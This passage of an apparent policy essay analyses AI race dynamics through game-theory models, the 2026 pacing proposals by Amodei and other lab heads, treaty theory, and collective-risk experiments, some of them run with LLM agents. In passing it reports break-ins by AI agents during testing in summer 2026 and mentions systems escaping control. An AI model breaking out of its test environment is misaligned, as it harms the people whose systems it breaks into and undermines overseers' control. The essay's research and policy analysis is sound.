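λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, which puts this cutoff at 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40. With a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3, or about 0.43, so the firms race. With a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.34, so both would rather pace. If the hazard grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

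The condition means that the hazard must be at least as large as the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. Suppose racing would raise profits by 20% a year and pacing by 10%. Two firms that care only about profit would then keep racing unless the chance of disaster reached about 10% a year. That is a very high risk for everyone else, and the threshold rises further if AI profits grow faster.

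Above the cutoff, pacing becomes possible but is not guaranteed. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at rate (1 − *g*)α, because it loses the full benefit of its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. It will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this rate, which is 1 in the example. At hazards between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by changing course alone. Above 1, pacing remains an equilibrium but permanent racing does not.

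In the range between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival does not respond. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to deter a firm that expects no response. If each firm instead goes slowly for as long as the other does, and races forever after a breach, neither gains by cheating. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each firm prefers to keep it even though no outside power can compel it to. An outside body may be needed to get the firms to start slowing down together, but not to make them continue.

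Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the safety threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms could restrain themselves at hazards where they would otherwise race. One rich country could therefore produce some of this restraint by funding the research, without any agreement with its rivals.

If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, however, the firms would have to stop for a long time to let safety catch up, and would still be exposed to the hazard while they waited. Beyond a certain gap they prefer to keep racing, even at hazards where they would have paced had they started level with the threshold. So although both raise the level of risk, a more dangerous technology can encourage restraint, while a larger backlog of safety work discourages it. This is a reason to agree early even if treaties can be negotiated quickly.

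### What rivals can see

A promise to race after a breach deters cheating only if the rival notices the breach. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. In their model, the rival sees only what is deployed, so a cheating firm can build a lead before anyone responds and keep it for the rest of the race.

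The lag matters only between the two cutoffs. Whatever its length, the firms race below the lower cutoff and can pace above the upper one. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm does better by cheating once the lag exceeds about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with "embedded evaluators", outsiders such as METR who work inside a company and follow its unreleased research.

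Holding back releases for safety could have the opposite effect if research continued, because rivals would know less about the company's progress and have more reason to suspect it of racing. The model also assumes that a system is dangerous only once deployed. The break-ins by AI agents during testing in the summer of 2026 show that this is too optimistic, and are another reason for outsiders to see unreleased systems.

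Fudenberg and Koh, however, cite a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the precipice*, in which the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. A team that knows it is just behind can see that skipping some checks might win the race, so it has more reason to gamble than a team that doesn't know where it stands. Fudenberg and Koh also cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who study how uncertainty about rivals of unequal ability affects investment in safety in international races.

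The two results are compatible because teams that cannot respond to one another can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to catch cheating. This suggests that inspectors should report whether each side is keeping to the agreed limit and say as little as possible about who is ahead. Publishing a ranking of everyone's secret models might make a close race worse.

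### When the harm falls on others

Han and colleagues reach a similar result to Fudenberg and Koh, using quite different methods. At low risk, developers race, and by their own measure they are right to do so. At moderate risk, they can end up in a race that leaves all of them worse off. At high risk, they become more cautious out of self-interest. If this described the real world, the need for international cooperation would rise and then fall as AI became more dangerous.

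But both models measure success by what developers earn, and neither includes the people who would die in an epidemic. When Han and colleagues let a disaster also destroy the earnings of careful rivals, the boundaries for a short race do not move, because a careful developer that meets a careless one would earn almost nothing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh say that the firms in their model lose only future profits in a disaster, and that pacing would be easier for firms that took some account of wider losses.

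A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance a year of a catastrophe that would destroy it and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is $10 billion a year, and everyone else's is $500 billion. If the damage to others doubled, the company's expected loss would stay the same, and so would its behaviour.

It is possible to add this harm to the three-zone model. Let a disaster cost outsiders *h* times the value of the prize. Developers' incentives do not change, so the upper boundary stays at 1 − 1/(3*s*). But if outsiders' losses count, it is better for everyone to be careful once

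*p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

With *s* = 1.5, the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.033 when outside harm is nine times the prize, and to 0.0033 when it is 99 times the prize. The zone in which developers need outside rules then covers nearly every value up to 0.78, leaving almost no zone in which carelessness is harmless.

The effect of rising risk therefore depends on whether a disaster becomes more likely or more severe, and on whom it would harm. If a disaster that would also ruin the developer becomes more likely, self-interest may eventually make the developer cautious. If a disaster becomes more severe for outsiders, self-interest adds no caution and the case for outside rules grows. The two dangers at the centre of the debate differ in how much they threaten the developer. A system that escapes control may well destroy the company that built it. A model that helps someone start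 an epidemic does most of its harm to other people, and its developer might survive as a business if nobody could prove the connection.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though states are in a somewhat different position from firms. Governments have more reason to slow down, because a government should care about its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits, and a large country would suffer a large share of any global catastrophe. But governments may also value being first more than firms do, since they fear military defeat as well as lost sales. The models do not show which of these differences would matter more.

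Developers will also restrain themselves at high risk only if they know the risk is high. In the three-zone model, they learn this by copying those who do well over many races. That may work for product failures, but nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard from the start. If one firm believed the hazard was 0.3 when it was really 0.9, it would value racing at 0.43 and pacing at 0.40, and would race. One overly optimistic firm can thus keep every firm racing at a hazard that would otherwise have stopped them.

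### The pacing proposals of 2026

Real companies began to discuss pacing openly in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The letter was mainly about whether states can slow AI down, and it left open when they should. OpenAI responded that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the letter.

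In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Fudenberg and Koh report that other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. This is roughly what their model would predict at intermediate hazard, where every firm prefers pacing but wants the others to do it too. These statements are weak evidence, though, because a company gives up nothing by making them.

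Anthropic has since given up some time in the race by delaying training of its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to his explanation, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

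The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly. The effect is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. The result shows how little time one company can gain by postponing one training run, although better security during those weeks could prevent a theft.

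The new essay also proposed a measure that would slow development more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to wait before they use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14. Lifland estimates the effects as follows, assuming that the waits apply to every new model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
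|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait achieves more than a single six-week delay because it recurs with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's model. That group also expects very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The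 estimated delays are reliable only if the model is right about how AI research speeds itself up, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

Several of Amodei's proposals address problems found in the race models. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, which would let rivals learn of a breach sooner. He would also let the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, which matters because companies do not bear most of that risk.

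Critics distrust the proposals because of who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh note the related worry that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A leader does have a motive to lock in its lead. In their model, though, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and both firms pace only after that. A rule that slowed everyone equally from the start would instead preserve Anthropic's lead. How a pacing rule treats followers is therefore a fair test of whose interests it serves.

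Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply about other countries. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that the United States could make the risks very small mostly by slowing down at home. He thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

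Amodei's own figures make it hard to rely on a slowdown in the United States alone. In September, as Gould and Bostock quote him, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In November he estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down for a year or two and China did not, it would lose that lead and probably fall behind. To gain the time he wants and stay ahead, the United States would have to slow China's progress too, by agreement or by other means such as restricting its chip supply.

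## Why high stakes can make treaties harder to sustain

No court or police force could enforce an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, and either country could leave. Economists have studied such treaties for more than thirty years, mostly for pollution. In Barrett's influential theory, set out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a treaty like this is stable only if no member would gain by quitting and no outsider would gain by joining.

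Few countries pass this test together. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, report that in the early models typically only two or three join, however many countries there are. The cause is free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any.

### Ten countries and one treaty

Suppose ten identical countries can each give up a dangerous line of research. A country that does so loses 1 unit of welfare but gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of *b* units. If *b* is between 0.1 and 1, no country will act alone, because it would lose more than it gained. Yet all ten would be better off if all of them acted.

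When *k* countries decide as a group, they gain from restraint only if *kb* is at least 1. The stable group is the smallest that meets this condition, so its size is 1/*b*, rounded up to a whole number.

If *b* is 0.3, that number is 4. Each member receives 1.2 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 0.2. No member leaves, because the other three would then receive only 0.9 each for giving up 1, so they would stop too and the country that left would lose its 0.2. An outsider receives 1.2 without giving up anything. As a fifth member it would receive 1.5 but give up 1, so it does not join. Each member's restraint provides 3 to the world and requires that member to give up 1, so the four together produce a net gain of 8, out of a possible 20.

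If the stakes double and *b* rises to 0.6, two countries are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the stable group shrinks to two. They secure a gain of 10 out of a possible 50. Other values of *b* give the following results:

| Benefit *b* | Stable group | Gain secured | Gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
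| 1.1 | No treaty needed | 100 | 100 |

All ten countries join the treaty only when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. As the stakes rise, full cooperation becomes more valuable, but fewer countries can sustain a treaty. Once *b* passes 1, each country acts out of self-interest.

The group shrinks because high stakes make it harder to threaten a quitting country believably. Ten members could agree to dissolve the treaty if anyone left, and if they all believed this, nobody would leave. But if one did leave when *b* is 0.6, the other nine would gain 4.4 each by carrying on and nothing by dissolving, so they would carry on. When *b* is 0.3, they would give up only 1.7 each by dissolving, so the threat is a little more believable. Some economists assume that any departure destroys the treaty, and Grabisch and colleagues explain that full cooperation can then survive. The two schools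 disagree mainly about what the remaining members would do.

The finding that higher stakes shrink the group also depends on restraint being all or nothing. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) lets countries choose how much to cut their emissions and finds that stable groups have two or three members whatever the stakes. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and make a fifth of the cuts that would be best for the world. As the stakes rise, so does the loss from cutting too little. It is therefore safer to conclude that higher stakes do not enlarge the group than that they always shrink it.

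### When every country's restraint is decisive

Some dangers have a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. Suppose each of the ten countries will lose 5 unless all ten exercise restraint, and restraint still means giving up 1. A country that quits would then save 1 but lose 5, so it stays. The treaty is still useful for getting everyone to start, because no country has a reason to act alone. After that, it needs no enforcement, and a worse catastrophe makes quitting even less attractive.

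*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that this also holds in a fuller model, provided that the catastrophe is bad enough relative to the cost of avoiding it. If a country quits, the remaining members can reduce their own efforts to the point where the quitter's best option is to make up the difference. The quitter then pays more outside the treaty than it did inside.

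This changes if nobody knows the threshold. Suppose the number of countries needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. If one country quits when all ten are taking part, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10%. Quitting adds 0.5 to the country's expected loss but saves it 1, so it quits. Each additional country that exercises restraint lowers every country's expected loss by 0.5, so this is the earlier ten-country problem with *b* at 0.5. The stable group has two members, which together reduce the chance of catastrophe from 100% to 80%, whereas all ten countries could remove the danger entirely for 1 each.

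Even slight uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe can make a treaty much harder to sustain. Barrett gives an example in which 20 countries must together make 600 units of effort to avoid catastrophe. If they know this threshold, the effort is worth its joint cost once catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, and a treaty can sustain it once each would lose about 421. If they know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, the loss that justifies the joint cost rises only to 55, but the loss needed for a treaty to eliminate the danger rises to 8,703.

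Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect, as long as the expected loss is the same. Governments could therefore disagree about the severity of an AI catastrophe and still cooperate if they knew exactly what would trigger it. Barrett concludes that fear of a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold "strengthens the imperative to cooperate without improving the prospects for collective action".

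### Penalties, payments and smaller groups

One remedy is to penalize countries that stay outside the treaty. In the ten-country example, a country that leaves the full group gains 1 by giving up restraint but loses *b*. A penalty of just over 0.4 would keep it in when *b* is 0.6, compared with just over 0.7 when *b* is 0.3. Higher stakes therefore reduce the penalty a treaty needs, if the burden of restraint stays the same.

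Nordhaus applies this idea to the climate. Members of his proposed club would maintain a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, none joins without the tariff. If the carbon price were $25 a ton and the other high-income countries were already members, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year with no tariff, but would gain it $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff. The threat of a tariff is more believable than a threat to dissolve the treaty, because a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it.

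In Nordhaus's model, the required carbon price equals the estimated damage from a ton of emissions, so obligations rise in proportion to the danger. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff secures all the potential gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff doesn't get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than meet the higher target. A treaty that grows stricter as the danger rises can therefore achieve less than a milder one, unless its penalties grow too.

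Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy (*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, 2008). Trade restrictions did help the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by making it costly for countries to stay outside.

Members can also pay reluctant countries to join. When *b* is 0.6, a third country would lose 0.4 by exercising restraint, while the two existing members would together gain 1.2, so they could compensate it and still come out ahead. But then every country has a reason to hold out for payment. Nordhaus adds that members may keep reopening the division of the gains. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The payments may also be large. *Side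 payments*, a simulation of climate clubs, puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The remaining option is to negotiate only among the few countries whose restraint matters most. This may suit frontier AI much better than the climate, where it achieves little because emissions come from everywhere.

### Which assumptions fit AI

If only two countries, the United States and China, can build the most dangerous systems, the ten-country problem largely disappears. If one quits, the other has no reason to continue alone, so the two can sustain any restraint that benefits both. Barrett's 2013 paper notes that up to three countries can sustain full cooperation in the standard model even without a catastrophic threshold, and that having few countries helps when the threshold is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*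 (2025) is a draft treaty built around the same two countries, and its premise is that no agreement is viable unless both take part.

Pollution models, however, leave out the prize for being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes it in a model of two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Its expected gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × (100 − 20), or 16. Accelerating also adds to the risk of catastrophe, which the model subtracts from both countries' payoffs.

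If that cost is between 0 and 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated. If it is above 16, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier in this model, the opposite of what happens among ten countries.

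This is because one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost, so each country's restraint is decisive, as it is with a known threshold. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the risk might be greater if both countries accelerated. If each contributed half of the cost, the total would have to exceed 32 before holding back became stable. How well a treaty would hold therefore depends partly on whether AI risk adds up across developers or comes almost entirely from the first to succeed.

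Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that greater harm from losing control can give states a self-interested reason to join a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states competing for a winner-take-all prize, their formulas imply that each will pause if the other does, provided the harm is more than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. A state will pause while its rival races only if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value.

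A large lead upsets this balance. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both race. It will pause alone once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of winning. Its rival will keep racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value, because the leader's pause is its best opportunity to catch up. If the United States has such a lead, China may be harder to persuade even if both governments fear the same catastrophe.

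Roussel and colleagues model uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, which makes racing a less reliable way to win. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the cutoff between equal rivals from 1.6 to about 0.8. Barrett's uncertainty is about how much restraint is enough, and it makes slightly less restraint look harmless. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to AI, and neither model shows which has the stronger effect. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible might readily agree to a pause, yet still allow its companies one slightly larger training run after another.

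Where the threshold for catastrophe is unknown, governments could agree on a limit themselves. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a proposal for closer control of systems that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or more and are also far more capable than earlier systems. An agreed limit would make it easier to settle what counts as a breach. But a training run just over the limit would be only slightly more dangerous than one just under it, so the other state's response, rather than fear of catastrophe, would have to deter small breaches.

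*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous for both sides that rational states would be unlikely to need an enforcement regime once their leaders understood this. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make an agreement possible, but it considers verification and assurance the hard part. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however great the shared harm.

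A breach may also be impossible to punish in time. A country that cheats on a pollution treaty can still be punished by its neighbours the following year, whereas one that wins a race to superintelligence may not have to fear them again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. On this measure, a limit that keeps both sides far from superintelligence is safer than one that lets them get close to it.

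The advantage of having only two leading states may not last. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more players, and cheaper computing could add players. A club could try to limit their number. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a counterpart of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would build on existing export controls on advanced chips. Access to chips could be a strong incentive to join for a country that cannot make its own. It would be a weaker incentive for China, which already faces American restrictions, unless the United States were willing to lift some of them in return.

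An exit cost can also help, and in an example by Grabisch and colleagues it can produce a larger stable group. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice is meant to give members time to stay ahead if an outsider starts to catch up. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would more than double in those four months.

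## What people do in experiments when the danger rises

Models of treaties give conflicting answers about whether rising danger brings closer cooperation, and they all depend on the assumption that countries calculate their interests correctly. Experimenters can avoid that assumption by giving people real money, telling them how likely they are to lose it, and recording what they do.

### The collective-risk game

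The most direct test of whether greater risk produces more cooperation comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, a 2008 paper by the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, they lose all of that money with a probability they have known from the start. Either way, players never get back what they paid in. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the experiment, a successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

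An equal split of the target is €20 each, or €2 a round. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk:

| Risk of losing everything if the fund falls short | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each player keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

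More groups cooperated when the risk was higher. Only the stated risk differed between the three sets of games, so it probably caused the difference. Five groups cooperated at the highest risk and none at the lowest. If risk had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about 3% of the time. One group cooperated at the middle risk, and a gap as wide as five against one would appear about 14% of the time, so the difference between the highest and middle levels is much less certain.

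The groups at 10% risk were better off keeping their money and taking the chance, so missing the target was not a meaningful failure. A rule that forced them to reach it would have cost each player an average of €16. The worrying result came at 90% risk, where half the groups missed a target that would have left them five times as well off as paying nothing.

*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 90% version without mentioning the climate, and 8 of 12 groups succeeded. The other four came very close to the target. People can therefore agree that a danger is grave and do most of what is needed to prevent it, yet still fail. A near miss is the worst way to lose, because a player who has paid nearly €20 and has a 90% chance of losing the rest can expect to keep only about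 €2.

Milinski's experiment raised only the likelihood of the disaster. It did not test what happens when a disaster becomes more severe.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made this threshold uncertain to test the theory that such uncertainty destroys cooperation. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play one of four versions of a game, with ten groups of ten players per version.

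Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than they had pledged. When players knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided disaster.

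When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the disaster and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, seven groups were certain to suffer it and the other three had at least an 80% chance. Yet the groups could have afforded safety, since with each player's €20 reserve, buying all 200 chips would have left everyone with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

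Groups facing an uncertain threshold still bought an average of 77 chips, about half as many as when the threshold was known. About 30% of players bought none, but 36% bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. If governments behave the same way, they might respond to an ill-defined danger by sharing test results and reporting incidents, which are relatively easy steps, but not by accepting the more demanding limits that would avert it.

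Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged. When it was uncertain, players proposed higher targets for the group and pledged slightly more, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. Players said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. This is another reason to put little weight on AI companies' statements of support for pacing.

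In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how precisely players need to know the threshold. The theory predicts a sharp dividing line. Suppose a group plans to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one expensive chip fewer. That saves the player €0.95, which is the price of €1 minus the €0.05 the chip would have returned. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, the missing chip adds 1/*w* to the chance of losing €15. Cutting back therefore pays when

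15/*w* < 0.95, or *w* > 15.8.

The results matched this closely:

| Threshold | Expected loss from one missing chip | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

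The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and may describe the same groups, so they may not be independent confirmation. The rows between them are new. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 reduced the number of safe groups from four to none, although the six other groups in the 10-chip version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster.

The formula also predicts that if the loss doubled to €30, the dividing line would move to about 32 chips, and full cooperation should become stable even with a threshold anywhere from 135 to 165. For the range from 100 to 200, the loss would have to exceed €95, more than six times the original. A more severe disaster should therefore offset a little uncertainty about the threshold, but not much. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test these predictions, because they kept the expected loss at €15 throughout.

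Nobody can say with anything like the precision these groups needed what level of capability would make an AI catastrophe likely. The idea of a threshold can still be useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which sums up this line of experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

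### When nobody knows how long is left

Uncertainty about the date of a disaster has a different effect. Fernández Domingos and colleagues divided 246 participants, mostly students in Brussels, into 41 groups and kept the risk at 90%. Some groups knew the game would last ten rounds. For others, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. For the rest, the chance was one in five, starting after round 6. All the groups knew that the game would last ten rounds on average.

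The groups succeeded in 8 of 12, 9 of 14 and 7 of 15 cases respectively. Fernández Domingos and colleagues write that large uncertainty "appears to reduce collective success", but by their own test, chance could easily explain differences of this size. The clearer result is that people paid earlier when they didn't know the deadline. Successful groups that didn't know it reached the target by about round 8, while those that knew it got there only in the last round.

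Successful groups also shared the cost less evenly when the deadline was uncertain. The share of their players who paid exactly €20 fell from 44% with a known deadline to 19% with the most uncertain one. Under an uncertain deadline, the groups that succeeded tended to be those whose players gave more after others had. Forecasters disagree about when AI might become catastrophic. On this evidence, their disagreement need not discourage governments from acting, and it might even lead governments to act sooner, as long as each can see what the others are contributing.

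A long delay before the reward seems to weaken cooperation. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes another experiment by Milinski and an international team. Players cooperated less if the reward for success came weeks later, and less still if the benefit went to future generations instead of to them.

### Unequal players and players who talk

States differ greatly in wealth, which makes it harder to define a fair contribution. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution* gave six players €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60 and set the target at half their total wealth. Splitting the target equally would take everything from the poorest player and a third from the richest, while asking everyone for half their money would take €10 from the poorest and €30 from the richest. The rich also had more to lose in a disaster, and so more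 reason to prevent it. Even so, the study found that players divided the effort unjustly, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that the poor contributed disproportionately.

Something similar could happen with AI if the countries with the least computing power were the most willing to accept limits. Their restraint would do little good, because limits on the leading developers matter most.

In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players to make the game more like international negotiations. Extortionate strategies prevailed. In game theory, an extortionate player contributes less than the others but makes it worthwhile for them to cover the shortfall. A country that could credibly threaten to keep racing might do the same in AI negotiations.

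Communication helps some groups. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups, including culturally mixed ones, did better when players could say how they felt and what they expected to happen. The improvement came from willing players, who kept contributing even when their group had fallen behind, while committed free riders did not change their behaviour. This suggests that a regular channel for talks between governments is worth having before there is an agreement to discuss, although it will not win over a state that has already decided to leave the effort to others.

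### AI agents as players

Researchers have begun to run these games with AI models instead of people, which is much cheaper. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play Milinski's game in groups of six copies of the same model, at eleven levels of risk from 0% to 100%.

Four of the five models paid in about the same amount at every risk above zero. At zero risk, when paying could not help anyone, four still paid about as much as usual. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk but its usual share at 10%. When asked separately, three of the models could mostly work out whether paying or keeping the money earned more on average at a given risk, but they paid about the same amount regardless.

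When Huynh and colleagues used one sentence in the instructions to tell the models that only their own final payoff mattered, two that had each paid about €20 at zero risk paid almost nothing. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then responded strongly to the level of risk, paying an average of 7.7 units out of 40 at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

Someone who had used these models to predict Milinski's results would have wrongly concluded that the stated risk hardly matters. Other comparisons of models with people gave mixed results. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine models with human data from a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. The model chosen for closer study reproduced the overall course of cooperation, which fell early and then levelled off, but did not consistently match human behaviour in finer detail. Huynh and colleagues also describe a study by Pham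 and others, *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which models played a game about a race to develop AI. Some recalled the rules correctly but calculated expected payoffs poorly.

We can learn very little about people from these experiments so far, but they are relevant to what could happen if governments let AI agents negotiate or manage shared safeguards for them. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas six copies of Gemini had always reached it. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. The Gemini copies had aimed for exactly the required total, which left no margin for a missing contribution. A company might plausibly deploy any of the five models tested in large numbers, but more capable models might play quite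 differently.

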